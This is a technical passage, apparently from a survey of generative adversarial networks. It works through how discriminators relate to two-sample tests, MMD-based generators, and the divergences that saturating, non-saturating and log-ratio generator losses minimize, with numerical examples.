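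A log density ratio, even a perfect one, needs a threshold before it can serve as a test. Cross-entropy training makes D = ½ the natural cutoff, which treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. In *Deep-testing*, Geenens, Lafaye de Micheaux and Zou (2026) choose the threshold separately from training. They train a network with cross-entropy to tell datasets that satisfy a null hypothesis from datasets that violate it. They then run the network on new null datasets and set the cutoff so that its output exceeds the cutoff for at most 5%, say, of them. In a comparison with nineteen other methods for detecting dependence between two variables, this method had the highest overall power.

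### Where the analogy breaks down

Lopez-Paz and Oquab say the discriminator's goal is to be the classifier two-sample test that best separates real from generated samples. This fairly describes the objective and how the test trains its classifier, but a GAN omits most of the rest of the test's procedure.

A GAN has no test set. Generated samples are new at each step, but the real ones come from a training set that the discriminator sees repeatedly. Even a very simple classifier can appear to separate identical distributions when it is scored on the data it was fitted to. Suppose that p = q = (0.8, 0.2) over the outcomes A and B, and that ten real draws contain nine As and one B while ten generated draws contain seven As and three Bs. The best fit to these twenty outcomes is D = 9/16 for A and 1/4 for B. It labels 60% of them correctly, and its cross-entropy is 0.661, which would imply a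 JSD of 0.032 even though the true JSD is zero. A large network can even memorize its training images, a problem covered in the section on finite data.

A GAN also differs from an ordinary two-sample test, in which q stays fixed while the classifier learns, because each generator step moves q toward outcomes that the current discriminator scores as more real. As in the previous section's example, suppose the generator responds to a fixed discriminator by producing only A. The discriminator that was optimal for q = (0.4, 0.6) then correctly labels 80% of real outcomes but none of the generated ones, so its accuracy is 40%, worse than chance. Yet the distributions still differ, and a new classifier that called B real and A generated would be right 60% of the time.

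This failure is a loss of power. If the generator matched the data exactly, a permutation test with the old discriminator's logits would still be valid on held-out samples. But as long as p and q differ, the generator is trained to make this discriminator miss the difference. That is one reason Lopez-Paz and Oquab evaluate a GAN with a fresh classifier and held-out data. They warn that the GAN's own discriminator may have overfitted to artifacts of its generator. Researchers have also trained new discriminators against a frozen generator to study vanishing gradients, as a later section describes.

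Nobody sets a false-positive rate for the discriminator. A training run may contain hundreds of thousands of updates, and no rule specifies which values of the loss count as evidence that p ≠ q. Applying a 5% cutoff after each update would not help much, because even if the generator were perfect, a valid test would still reject about 50 times in 1,000.

The largest difference is that a two-sample test uses the classifier's output to reach a decision, while a GAN uses the discriminator's gradient to train the generator. Suppose all the real data lie at x = 0 and all generated samples at x = 1. A discriminator whose logit jumps from +1 to −1 at x = 0.5 and one whose logit is 1 − 2x both classify every sample correctly, and they are equally good as tests. But the first has zero slope at x = 1 and gives the generator no direction, while the second has a slope of −2, so moving a sample toward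 the data raises its score. The Neyman–Pearson lemma concerns only the logit's values at the samples, not its slope.

Comparing the discriminator to a two-sample test justifies its loss and explains its ideal output, but the test's guarantees do not carry over to GAN training.

### What a failure to reject means

At the GAN equilibrium, the discriminator can do no better than chance, which resembles a two-sample test failing to reject p = q. Failing to reject is weak evidence that the distributions are equal, because a test with low power usually fails to reject even when they differ.

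Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how weak classifier tests can be against modern image generators in *Zero-Flow Two-Sample Tests*. They compared 1,000 real images from CIFAR-10 with 1,000 generated ones at the 5% significance level. The classifier tests used half of these images for training and the other half for testing. The generators included StyleGAN-XL, a GAN, and ScoreSDE, a diffusion model. The table gives the percentage of trials in which each test detected a difference.

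| Test | ScoreSDE | Rectified flow | MeanFlow | StyleGAN-XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, accuracy | 6.9 | 5.7 | 8.1 | 12.6 |
| Classifier, mean logit | 8.0 | 6.3 | 10.0 | 14.2 |
| MMD-FUSE (kernel test) | 17.0 | 27.0 | 79.0 | 18.0 |
| ZF-SNR (their test) | 32.3 | 40.3 | 59.6 | 36.3 |
| FID of the generator | 6.48 | 7.38 | 7.48 | 6.29 |

On rectified flow, the accuracy test detected the difference only slightly more often than a test that rejects at random 5% of the time. On StyleGAN-XL, it detected the difference in 13% of trials, which corresponds to a true accuracy of about 50.8% by the power formula above. ZF-SNR, which learns a different kind of score from the same images, detected the difference about three times as often, so an accuracy near 50% may only reflect a weak classifier. Using the mean logit instead of the accuracy helped a little, consistent with the Neyman–Pearson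 argument, but what the network had learned mattered far more.

StyleGAN-XL has the best FID of the four generators, but every test that Wang and colleagues ran detected it more often than ScoreSDE, so FID and the tests respond to different errors.

High dimension makes the problem worse. *Finite-Sample Calibration and Power Benchmarks in Two-Sample Random-Integration Tests* (2026) reports simulations in which two distributions differ weakly along one direction that involves many coordinates, and the test has to learn this direction from small samples (N = 40). The rate of false rejections stayed between 4.2% and 4.8%, as it should, but power fell from 34% in 20 dimensions to 12% in 100 and 7% in 300. A test given this direction in advance had a power of about 92% in all three cases, so almost all of the lost power came from having to learn the direction.

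Other recent tests reduce this drawback but don't remove it. In *Neural Wasserstein Two-Sample Tests*, Hu and Lin (2026) search for a few projections of the data along which the distributions differ most, then train a network on the projected samples. Their test's cutoff doesn't depend on the dimension or the training algorithm. English and colleagues train one denoising network on each dataset and test whether each removes noise better from its own kind of data. On their benchmarks, this test had up to 33 percentage points more power than the strongest competing test, and it keeps some power whenever each network fits its own data better than the other network does. The validity of learned tests is now largely solved, provided the test data are separate from the training data. Wang and colleagues still consider it an open problem to develop a full finite-sample theory of how well the learned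 part works.

One response is to stop testing for exact equality, which no trained model achieves. Chen and Lei, who evaluate classifiers rather than image generators, test the null hypothesis that the separation between two distributions is below a tolerance δ. Rejecting it means the difference is large enough to matter. Failing to reject it still does not prove that the distributions are close, because the separation any one classifier finds is only a lower bound on the true separation.

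### Generators trained against a fixed test

If a two-sample test statistic has a formula, a generator can be trained to minimize it directly. *Training generative neural networks via Maximum Mean Discrepancy optimization* (Dziugaite, Roy and Ghahramani, 2015) does this with a test based on a kernel, a function k(x, y) that measures how similar two points are. Li, Swersky and Zemel proposed the same idea independently.

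The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the largest difference between the mean of a function over the data and its mean over generated samples, taken over a restricted class of functions. The maximizing function plays the role of the discriminator. When the class is the set of functions of bounded size that a kernel generates, the maximum has a closed form:

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] − 2 E[k(x, y)] + E[k(y, y′)]

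Here x and x′ are independent real samples, and y and y′ are independent generated ones. For A and B, k is 1 when two outcomes are equal and 0 when they differ. The three averages are 0.68, 0.44 and 0.52, so MMD² = 0.68 − 0.88 + 0.52 = 0.32. With a Gaussian kernel on continuous data, the MMD is zero only when p = q.

Training needs only one loop because there is no discriminator to update between generator steps. In each step, the generator produces a batch, the algorithm averages the kernel over pairs of samples, and the gradient flows back through the generated points. The middle term of the formula pulls generated samples toward real ones, and the last term pushes them away from each other. Dziugaite and colleagues also proved that, given enough samples, minimizing the estimated MMD gives a generator whose true MMD is close to the lowest its architecture allows. The guarantee weakens as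 the set of possible generators becomes richer, and it assumes the optimizer finds the minimum.

The method scored 315 on MNIST, against 225 for the original GAN, on the Gaussian-based likelihood estimate from the 2014 experiments, but its digits had many visible artifacts. Dziugaite and colleagues suggested that the score might favor their method because the MMD is itself a squared difference between two kernel density estimates. Theis and colleagues had earlier found that simple cluster centres outscore real digits on this measure, which supports the suspicion.

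A fixed kernel cannot learn which features matter. Hu and Lin cite theory and simulations in which the power of MMD tests falls quickly as the dimension grows, and Dziugaite and colleagues expected better pictures from a kernel designed for images. Learning the kernel during training would reintroduce an adversary that has to be updated as the generator changes. A classifier is not always the stronger test, however. In the table above, MMD-FUSE, which combines many kernels and does not have to set data aside for training, beat both classifier tests on all four generators.

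### Three strategies in one game

Maximum likelihood also avoids a learned opponent, but does so by using the model's density. Goodfellow related it to GANs and noise-contrastive estimation (NCE) by treating all three as ways to play a game whose value V is the classifier's log-likelihood. The methods differ in where the model appears in the game and in what produces the "generated" samples.

| Method | The model is | Source of generated samples |
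|---|---|---|
| NCE | inside the classifier | a fixed noise distribution |
| Self-contrastive estimation | inside the classifier | a copy of the model, renewed at every step |
| GAN | the generator | the model itself |

NCE's classifier is D = r/(r + q), where r is the explicit model density and q is the noise density. NCE works badly if the noise is too easy to recognize, because the classifier can then succeed with a crude r. One remedy is to use noise that resembles the data. In the extreme version, the noise comes from the current model, which is the best available imitation. Goodfellow called this self-contrastive estimation and proved that its expected gradient is half the maximum likelihood gradient.

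The proof is short. Right after the copy, r = q and D = ½ everywhere. Real samples therefore push the logit up with weight ½ and generated samples push it down with weight ½. Only r depends on the parameter θ that training adjusts (the copy stays fixed), so the gradient of V is

½ E_p[∂ log r/∂θ] − ½ E_q[∂ log r/∂θ]

The second average is zero because q equals r at that moment and the probabilities in r always add up to 1. This leaves half the gradient of the expected log-likelihood.

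Suppose the model for A and B has r = (0.4, 0.6), and θ is the log-odds of A. Then ∂ log r/∂θ is 0.6 for A and −0.4 for B, and the maximum likelihood gradient is 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.4. In the self-contrastive game, the real samples contribute half of that, 0.2, and the generated samples contribute −½ (0.4 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.4) = 0. The gradient of V therefore points in the right direction, but its value does not measure progress, because the classifier assigns probability ½ to every sample at the start of each step, which always makes V equal to −log 4.

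Goodfellow's second result is that a GAN cannot follow the maximum likelihood gradient in this way. A generator step lowers E_q[f(x)] for some function f. To match maximum likelihood, f must equal −p/q, up to a constant, but the original game with an optimal discriminator gives f = log(1 − D) = −log(1 + p/q). For A and B, f is −1.10 and −0.29, where maximum likelihood requires −2 and −0.33. Goodfellow states the result for every possible discriminator, which is slightly too strong. A discriminator that output 1 − exp(−p/q) would give the right f, but training on V doesn't produce that discriminator.

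The optimal discriminator contains the necessary information, since exp(s) = p/q, so one could change the generator's cost to −exp(s). Goodfellow expected this to work poorly in practice. An untrained generator almost never produces a sample that resembles the data, so p/q is close to zero for nearly every sample, and the average depends on the few that do resemble the data.

The third result is that GANs lack the convergence guarantee described in the previous section, while maximum likelihood and NCE have one. Those two methods each maximize one fixed function, so under mild conditions they at least converge to a critical point, even if it is not the best one, whereas a GAN has no single function that both networks improve.

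### When distinguishability and likelihood coincide

Goodfellow's second result concerns gradients and leaves open whether generating samples that are hard to distinguish from the data is a different goal from giving the data a high likelihood. Alvarez-Melis, Garg and Kalai (2022) argue in *Why GANs are overkill for NLP* that the two goals differ only when the model family is too limited.

They begin with a case where the goals conflict. Suppose we model the ages of all living people as uniform between 0 and some maximum m. Maximum likelihood sets m to the age of the oldest person, 119 when they wrote, because any smaller value gives that person probability zero. But this model puts about 17% of people at 100 or older, so a classifier could easily distinguish its samples from real ages. A smaller m would make the model much harder to distinguish from the real population, but its likelihood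 would be zero.

The conflict disappears for log-linear models, which have the form q(x) ∝ exp(Σ θᵢ fᵢ(x)) for a set of features fᵢ with values between 0 and 1. A neural language model with a softmax output fits this description if we take its last hidden layer as the features. Each feature can also serve as a classifier, whose advantage is the difference between its mean on generated samples and its mean on real ones. The derivative of KL(p || q) with respect to θᵢ is exactly this advantage:

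∂KL(p || q)/∂θᵢ = E_q[fᵢ] − E_p[fᵢ]

At the maximum likelihood solution, all these derivatives are zero, so none of the features can distinguish the model from the data. Conversely, a GAN that used these features as its discriminators and converged would reach the maximum likelihood solution. For A and B, with a single feature that equals 1 for A, the derivative is 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4. This is the negative of the likelihood gradient computed above, and its size is the total variation between p and q.

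Alvarez-Melis and colleagues extend the argument to classifiers that are not among the model's features. Suppose f flags generated samples with advantage a. Then the reweighted model

q′(x) ∝ q(x) exp(−a f(x))

has an average log-loss on the data at least a²/2 lower than before. In the example, let f flag B. Its advantage is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, so the guaranteed improvement is 0.08. Reweighting gives q′ = (0.499, 0.501), and the expected log-loss actually falls by 0.14, from 0.835 to 0.695. They also prove a converse: if some q′ has a lower log-loss than q, and the two never differ by more than a constant factor, then the logarithm of q/q′, suitably rescaled, is a classifier that distinguishes q from the data.

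So we can use any successful discriminator to find a model with a higher likelihood, and any such model gives us a discriminator. This requires the model family to include q′. A neural network can grow to incorporate the discriminator, but the uniform distributions in the age example cannot.

Reweighting also requires dividing by a sum over all possible x, which is infeasible for whole sentences. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues avoid this by applying the discriminator to one word at a time, given the words before it, so the sum runs only over the vocabulary. Repeating the reweighting for a polynomial number of steps produces a model whose text the available discriminators can barely distinguish from the training text. They conclude that for text, where likelihoods are easy to compute, a GAN is a roundabout way to maximize likelihood.

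The image generators for which people built GANs can't use the same shortcut, because they have no q(x) to multiply by exp(−a f(x)). They can learn from a discriminator only by moving their samples along its gradient, and the size of that gradient depends on the generator's loss.

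## The generator's loss: saturating, non-saturating and log-ratio forms

The generator's loss depends on a generated sample x through the discriminator's logit s(x). By the chain rule, its gradient at x is the derivative of the loss with respect to s, multiplied by the slope of s at x. The slope comes from the discriminator and sets the direction in which x moves, so the loss only determines how much weight each sample gets.

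Three losses are common. The saturating loss, log(1 − D), comes from the minimax game. The non-saturating loss is −log D. The log-ratio loss is −log(D/(1 − D)), which is simply −s. Since dD/ds = D(1 − D), their derivatives are

d/ds log(1 − D) = −D(1 − D)/(1 − D) = −D
d/ds (−log D) = −D(1 − D)/D = −(1 − D)
d/ds (−s) = −1

All three derivatives are negative, so gradient descent always raises the logit. *Learning Discriminative Geometry for Drifting Models* (2026) covers such losses with one formula, −E[g(s)] for an increasing function g.

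| Loss | Derivative | s = −5 | s = 0 | s = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturating, log(1 − D) | −D | −0.0067 | −0.5 | −0.9933 |
| Non-saturating, −log D | −(1 − D) | −0.9933 | −0.5 | −0.0067 |
| Log-ratio, −log(D/(1 − D)) | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

At s = −5, the discriminator assigns a probability of more than 99% that the sample is generated, which is common early in training. The non-saturating gradient is 148 times as large as the saturating one at this point, which is why Goodfellow and colleagues recommended the non-saturating loss.

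Raising the learning rate with the saturating loss would not have the same effect as switching to the non-saturating loss, because the two losses also weight samples differently within a batch. Suppose nine of ten generated samples have a logit of −5 and one has a logit of 5. The one convincing sample gets 94% of the total weight under the saturating loss but less than 0.1% under the non-saturating loss, which gives nearly all the weight to the nine unconvincing samples.

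The log-ratio loss is the sum of the saturating and non-saturating losses, so its weight is D + (1 − D) = 1 for every sample. *Probability Functional Descent* (2019) uses this sum to avoid saturation.

### A game that is no longer zero-sum

The minimax game is zero-sum, so the two players' losses always change by equal and opposite amounts. This is no longer true when the generator uses the non-saturating loss. On a generated sample, the discriminator's loss is −log(1 − D) and the generator's is −log D. If the discriminator's logit rises from −5 to −4, the generator's loss falls by 0.989 but the discriminator's rises by only 0.011.

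With the non-saturating loss, q = p and D = ½ is still an equilibrium, because when D = ½ the generator's loss is log 2 whatever it produces. But the generator no longer minimizes the maximum of V over D, so the proof that it minimizes the JSD doesn't apply.

Fedus, Rosca and colleagues point out in *Many Paths to Equilibrium* (2017) that many criticisms of "standard GANs" concern only the saturating version. The code for the 2014 paper contains both losses, but its published configurations use the non-saturating one, as do most later GANs. The theory of the original game therefore describes a loss that people rarely used.

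### The divergence behind each gradient

Suppose the discriminator is optimal for the generator's current distribution, q₀. The discriminator stays fixed during the generator's step, so its logit remains log(p/q₀) while the generator's distribution q changes. To find which divergence a loss reduces, we need a function of q whose gradient matches the loss's gradient at q = q₀.

The convergence argument for the minimax game shows that V, with D fixed at D*, has the same gradient as max V. The saturating loss therefore has the gradient of 2 JSD(p, q).

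The expected log-ratio loss is E_q[log(q₀/p)]. To connect it to the reverse KL divergence, multiply and divide by q₀ inside the logarithm:

KL(q || p) = E_q[log(q₀/p)] + KL(q || q₀)

The last term is zero at q = q₀. This is its minimum, so its gradient there is zero too. The log-ratio loss therefore has the gradient of KL(q || p). Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, use this argument and credit the observation to Ferenc Huszár. (They print the last term with a minus sign, a slip that has no effect because the gradient vanishes.)

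Since the log-ratio loss is the sum of the other two, the non-saturating loss is the log-ratio loss minus the saturating one. Its gradient is therefore that of

KL(q || p) − 2 JSD(p, q)

This is Theorem 2.5 of Arjovsky and Bottou. They worried about the minus sign, because minimizing −2 JSD on its own would push the two distributions apart, and wrote that it "seems like a fault in the update". *A Review on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) calls the objective contradictory.

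Shannon, Battenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Non-saturating GAN training as divergence minimization*, showed that the two terms combine into a single divergence. With m = ½p + ½q, the subtracted term is 2 JSD = KL(p || m) + KL(q || m). Then

KL(q || p) − KL(q || m) = Σ q log(m/p)
−KL(p || m) = Σ p log(m/p)

Adding these gives Σ (p + q) log(m/p), and p + q = 2m, so

KL(q || p) − 2 JSD(p, q) = 2 KL(½p + ½q || p)

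Like any KL divergence, KL(½p + ½q || p) is never negative. It is zero only when the mixture ½p + ½q equals p, which means q = p. Shannon and colleagues named this divergence the softened reverse KL.

In the running example, p = (0.8, 0.2) and q = (0.4, 0.6). The reverse KL is 0.3819 and twice the JSD is 0.1726, so the difference is 0.2093. The mixture is (0.6, 0.4), and the new formula gives

2 × [0.6 log(0.6/0.8) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.2)] = 2 × 0.10465 = 0.2093

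The gradients also show why the minus sign is harmless. The reverse KL pushes every sample toward a higher logit with weight 1, and subtracting 2 JSD reduces that weight to 1 − D. Since 1 − D is never negative, the subtraction weakens the push, mostly on samples that already look real, but never reverses it.

These results concern the loss's gradients, but its value behaves differently. With the optimal discriminator for the A/B example, the non-saturating loss is 0.994, compared with 0.693 when q = p. The difference is 0.301, not 0.2093. Shannon and colleagues advise against using this loss to monitor training because it may not fall when the generator improves. They suggest estimating the softened reverse KL from the discriminator's logits instead.

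### Quality over coverage

The divergences treat two kinds of error very differently. In the first, the generator never produces 20% of the data but produces the rest in the right proportions. In the second, 20% of the generator's output never occurs in the data, and the rest follows the data exactly. The table multiplies the JSD and the softened reverse KL by 4, as Shannon and colleagues do, so that all four measures agree when q is very close to p.

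| Divergence | Omits 20% of the data | 20% of output is impossible |
|---|---|---|
| KL(p \|\| q) | infinite | 0.223 |
| 4 JSD(p, q) | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| KL(q \|\| p) | 0.223 | infinite |
| 4 KL(½p + ½q \|\| p) | 0.147 | infinite |

KL(p || q) gives an unbounded penalty when the generator misses part of the data, and the JSD penalizes missed data and unrealistic samples equally. The softened reverse KL strongly penalizes unrealistic samples and gives the smallest penalty of the four divergences for missed data, so it favors quality over coverage even more than the reverse KL does.

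Shannon and colleagues express this with two "tail weights". The first measures how strongly a divergence penalizes points where q is far larger than p, and the second measures the same for points where p is far larger than q. The weights are (1, 2) for KL(p || q), (1, 1) for the JSD, (2, 1) for the reverse KL and (2, 0) for the softened reverse KL. A divergence has an upper limit only if both weights are below 2. The JSD has an upper limit, so it flattens out and gives a weak gradient when the distributions are far apart. The softened reverse KL has no upper limit.

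They suggest that the (2, 0) weights explain why GANs tend to produce good but insufficiently varied samples, which the section on mode collapse examines. Their check on a large model supports this only weakly. They fixed the generator of StyleGAN, a face model trained with the non-saturating loss and a gradient penalty, and trained its discriminator on a further 6,000 examples. The discriminator separated most real images from generated ones, but the logits had no heavy tail at either end that would suggest large missing groups. A learned discriminator can miss such groups, so the result doesn't rule them out.

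### Whether the losses share a fixed point

When Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the non-saturating loss, they said it leads to "the same fixed point" as the original. This is true if the generator can represent the data distribution, because all the divergences above are zero at q = p and positive elsewhere. Near that point the dynamics also agree, because D is close to ½ and both losses weight each sample by about ½.

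It is false if the generator can't match the data, which is the normal case for images. Suppose the data consist of three outcomes, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.5, 0.45 and 0.05. The generator can choose the probability of A freely but has to produce B and C equally often. It therefore can't produce the common B without also producing too much of the rare C. With an optimal discriminator throughout, gradient descent on each loss ends at a different generator:

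| Training method | Divergence minimized | Probability of A | Probability of B, and of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | KL(p \|\| q) | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| Saturating | JSD | 0.548 | 0.226 |
| Log-ratio | Reverse KL | 0.625 | 0.188 |
| Non-saturating | Softened reverse KL | 0.684 | 0.158 |

The generator trained with the non-saturating loss avoids C the most and loses the most coverage of B, which makes up 45% of the data but only 16% of the generator's output.

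Shannon and colleagues tested the same point by training GANs. The data came from an equal mixture of two Gaussians, one with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.3, the other with mean 2 and standard deviation 1. The generator was a single Gaussian whose mean and standard deviation both started at 1.8. The discriminator was a small network with two hidden layers of 20 units, updated five times for each of the 4,000 generator steps. They also ran versions with the exact optimal discriminator in place of the network.

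The generator's parameters approximately converged to the minimum of the JSD with the saturating loss and to the minimum of the softened reverse KL with the non-saturating loss, whether the discriminator was learned or exact. The experiment confirms that the two losses have different fixed points, at least for a two-parameter generator on one-dimensional data, where the discriminator can stay close to its optimum.

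The same mistake appears in work on f-GANs. Nowozin and colleagues proposed a non-saturating variant in which the generator maximizes the average of the discriminator's output T over generated samples. The conference version of their paper argued that this preserves the fixed points and the direction of the gradient. Shannon and colleagues reply that the argument holds only when q is already close to p. For KL(p || q), the optimal T is 1 + log(p/q), so maximizing its average over generated samples minimizes the reverse KL, KL(q || p). Someone who chose KL(p || q) because it favors covering all of the data would, with the non-saturating variant, be minimizing a divergence that tends to fit only part of it.

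*The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) still presents the non-saturating loss in the older way, as a practical fix for weak gradients, and doesn't mention that this loss changes the divergence.

### Do GANs minimize a divergence at all?

Fedus and colleagues argued against understanding GAN training as the minimization of a divergence. A divergence can describe the equilibrium without describing the path toward it. They held that a GAN can approach the equilibrium in many ways that do not reduce any particular divergence at every step.

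They first argued from the case of two widely separated Gaussians, where the JSD is almost flat but the non-saturating loss has a large gradient even when the discriminator is optimal. If the data have mean 0 and the generated samples have mean 10, both with standard deviation 1, the optimal logit is 50 − 10x. At x = 10, the logit is −50 and its slope is −10, so the non-saturating gradient has a size of about 10, while the saturating one is about 2 × 10⁻²¹.

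Shannon and colleagues answer that this calculation compares the wrong quantities. The large gradient is the gradient of the softened reverse KL, which is steep when the Gaussians are far apart. The example shows that the non-saturating loss does not minimize the JSD, but does not rule out that it minimizes something else.

The second argument is harder to dismiss. Fedus and colleagues adapted a thought experiment from the paper that introduced Wasserstein GANs. They placed the data on a line in a higher-dimensional space and started the generator on a parallel line. Because the lines don't touch, the JSD stays at log 2 and gives the generator no direction to move in. The softened reverse KL is infinite, so it doesn't help either. The non-saturating GAN still moved its line onto the data.

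It could do so because the discriminator was a small, smooth network. Its logit still sloped toward the data between and around the lines, where neither distribution has any mass. The proof by Shannon and colleagues doesn't cover this case because it assumes that p and q have positive densities everywhere. This assumption often fails in ordinary GANs, and they recommend adding noise throughout the generator, including at its output, to make it true.

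A further result from Fedus and colleagues also fits poorly with the divergence view. If the generator were following a divergence, a better-trained discriminator should give it a better gradient. But with 100 discriminator updates per generator update, the non-saturating GAN did worse than with 1, 5 or 10. Its fit also worsened as the dimension grew at a fixed learning rate, although gradient penalties on the discriminator helped with both problems. (The next section explains why a nearly perfect discriminator can be a poor teacher.)

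Jolicoeur-Martineau (2018), in *GANs beyond divergence minimization*, raised a more basic objection. A divergence should be smallest when the discriminator cannot tell real samples from generated ones, at D = ½. The usual generator losses are smallest when D = 1 on every generated sample, so minimizing them pushes D past the equilibrium value of ½. After a generator step, the discriminator is also no longer optimal, so its objective no longer equals a divergence. In practice, the estimated divergence can even become negative, which is impossible for a true divergence.

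Most of this is resolved because gradient descent uses only the slope of the loss at the current point, not its value. If the discriminator is optimal when the step begins, the loss has the same slope as a genuine divergence, even though its value and minimum are different. After a small step, training the discriminator further gives the next slope. Jolicoeur-Martineau accepts this as a possible reconciliation, but only for GANs that train the discriminator for many iterations between generator steps, and notes that a leading face generator of the time used a single discriminator update.

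Jolicoeur-Martineau also tried a range of generator losses on a two-dimensional spiral and on CIFAR-10. Some were true divergences given an optimal discriminator, such as a type that pulled D on generated samples toward ½ instead of 1. Most of the losses converged and gave samples of comparable quality, and the true divergences had no advantage. This suggests that identifying a loss's divergence is of limited use for predicting how well the loss works. It doesn't refute the claim about gradients, because losses with different targets can perform similarly when the architecture limits quality more than the loss does.

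In *Improved generator objectives for GANs*, Poole, Alemi and colleagues (2016) proposed separating the two networks' tasks. The discriminator estimates the density ratio u = p/q, and the generator can then target any f-divergence, with the estimate exp(s) substituted for u. The discriminator's loss need not correspond to the same divergence. For the non-saturating loss, they obtained f(u) = log(1 + 1/u).

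When they fitted a single Gaussian to a mixture of two using this objective, it covered only the taller peak, and they found this tendency even stronger than with the reverse KL. They also trained otherwise identical models on CIFAR-10 with different generator objectives. The objectives that least penalize missing parts of the data produced too many green and brown images. Those that penalize it heavily, such as KL(p || q), gave more varied colors and classes with no visible loss of quality. They judged the images by eye and cautioned that this is unreliable.

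Shannon and colleagues agree with this account but correct the divergence. Substituting the optimal discriminator into the loss gives the right value, log(1 + q/p) averaged over q. But q appears in both the average and the ratio, and a generator step changes only the average because the discriminator is fixed. Gradient descent on Poole and colleagues' divergence would weight each sample by 1 − D², whereas the non-saturating loss weights it by 1 − D. The two weights are nearly equal for samples that look fake, which is why both accounts predict similar behavior.

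In *MonoFlow*, Yi, Zhu and Liu (2023) treat the generated samples as particles that move along the gradient of h(log(p/q)), where h can be any increasing function. They prove that if the particles move freely and the density ratio is always up to date, this motion reduces KL(q || p) until q = p. The choice of h changes only the speed of each particle. As a demonstration, they trained generators on photographs of faces with the logit loss −s and with −arcsinh(s), and both produced recognizable faces.

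Yi and colleagues present this as a reason to abandon the idea that a GAN estimates a divergence and then minimizes it. They object that the discriminator is a function of x alone, so it can't represent how the density ratio would change if the generator changed. But they also prove that for every h the particles follow the steepest descent of some f-divergence, so the disagreement is narrower than it sounds. With an optimal discriminator and overlapping densities, every increasing function of the logit gives a loss that reduces a divergence, and neither Fedus and colleagues nor Jolicoeur-Martineau refutes this. Real GANs often violate both conditions, and then the divergence doesn't reliably predict what training will do.

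The particle account is limited because a generator's samples all depend on the same parameters and can't move independently. The choice of h can therefore affect where training ends as well as its speed, as the three-outcome example showed.

### Tunable losses and other weightings

If any increasing function will do, the weight on each sample becomes something to design. Welfert and colleagues, whose tunable losses replace the logarithm with a power, give the two networks separate parameters, α_D and α_G. In the non-saturating version, the generator minimizes

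α_G/(α_G − 1) × (1 − D^(1 − 1/α_G))

which becomes −log D as α_G approaches 1. Its derivative with respect to the logit is −D^(1 − 1/α_G) (1 − D). For a sample with a logit of −5, the weight is 148 at α_G = ½, 0.993 at α_G = 1 and 0.081 at α_G = 2. A larger α_G therefore reduces the influence of samples that the discriminator confidently rejects.

The discriminator's parameter α_D scales its optimal logit, which is α_D log(p/q). Setting α_D = ½ therefore halves the logit's slope everywhere and makes the discriminator less confident.

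Welfert and colleagues motivate this with a generator that has 90% of its samples close to the data and 10% far away. The non-saturating loss gives the outliers by far the largest gradients, and since all samples share parameters, correcting the outliers can move the good samples away from the data. They recommend α_D below 1 with α_G at or above 1. On images of faces and classrooms, these settings made the FID less sensitive to the learning rate and the length of training than with the original GAN or a squared-loss GAN.

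They also prove that the non-saturating version minimizes an f-divergence whenever α_D + α_G > α_D α_G. Like Poole and colleagues, they substitute the optimal discriminator into the loss. When both parameters equal 1, this substitution gives log(1 + 1/u) again, up to a constant, so the correction by Shannon and colleagues applies here too. The theorem shows that the ideal solution is q = p, but it doesn't identify the divergence that a generator step reduces when the discriminator is fixed.

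The choice of weighting matters again in training one-step image generators from diffusion models, which normally need many steps per image. In *One-step Diffusion Models with f-Divergence Distribution Matching*, Xu, Nie and Vahdat (2025) derive the weight for any f-divergence. If r is the density ratio p/q, gradient descent on the divergence moves each sample along the slope of log r with weight r² f″(r), where f″ is the second derivative of f. For the JSD, the softened reverse KL and the reverse KL, the weights are r/(r + 1), 1/(r + 1) and 1. With r = D/(1 − D), these become D, 1 − D and 1, the same weights as in the first table of this section.

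For KL(p || q), the weight is r itself, or exp(s), which ranges from 0.0067 at a logit of −5 to 148 at a logit of 5. This loss gives better coverage, but its weights vary so widely that a few samples can dominate a batch, and the gradient has high variance.

In Xu and colleagues' method, a discriminator supplies only the density ratio used to compute the weights. The direction comes from the diffusion model and a second network that estimates the slope of log q. Earlier methods of this kind used the reverse KL, whose weight is constant. Replacing it with the JSD gave the best one-step results at the time on ImageNet-64, a benchmark of small photographs, and on text-to-image generation, even though the JSD saturates. On CIFAR-10, divergences with better coverage did best. *Uni-Instruct* (2025) likewise reports lower FID for KL(p || q), and for its sum with the reverse KL, than for divergences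 that favor quality.

*Score-of-Mixture Training* (2025) prefers the non-saturating loss for one-step generators and describes the log-ratio loss as prone to vanishing gradients. The log-ratio loss's derivative with respect to the logit is always −1, so its gradient can vanish only if the logit itself is flat at the generated samples, and none of the losses in this section can correct that. For the same discriminator, the non-saturating loss gives every sample a smaller gradient than the log-ratio loss does.

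## Perfect discriminators and vanishing gradients

The gradient at a generated sample can be close to zero for two reasons. The discriminator's logit may be flat there, or the generator loss may give the sample almost no weight. A different loss can correct the second problem.

### Saturated sigmoids and flat logits

Suppose the data follow N(0, 1), a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the generator produces N(6, 1). The optimal logit is the log density ratio,

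s(x) = ½(x − 6)² − ½x² = 18 − 6x

At x = 6, the centre of the generated samples, the logit is −18 and D is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸. But the logit's slope is −6 everywhere. The saturating loss multiplies this slope by D, giving a gradient of size 9 × 10⁻⁸, while the non-saturating loss multiplies it by 1 − D, giving a gradient of size about 6.

A second discriminator has a logit of 18 below x = 2 and −18 above x = 4, falling linearly in between. It also switches from "real" to "generated" at x = 3, so both discriminators have the same accuracy, 99.87%. But the second gives no gradient at x = 6 under any loss.

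| Generator loss | Gradient size at x = 6, logit 18 − 6x | Gradient size at x = 6, logit flat at −18 |
|---|---|---|
| Saturating | 9 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 |
| Non-saturating | 6 | 0 |
| Log-ratio | 6 | 0 |

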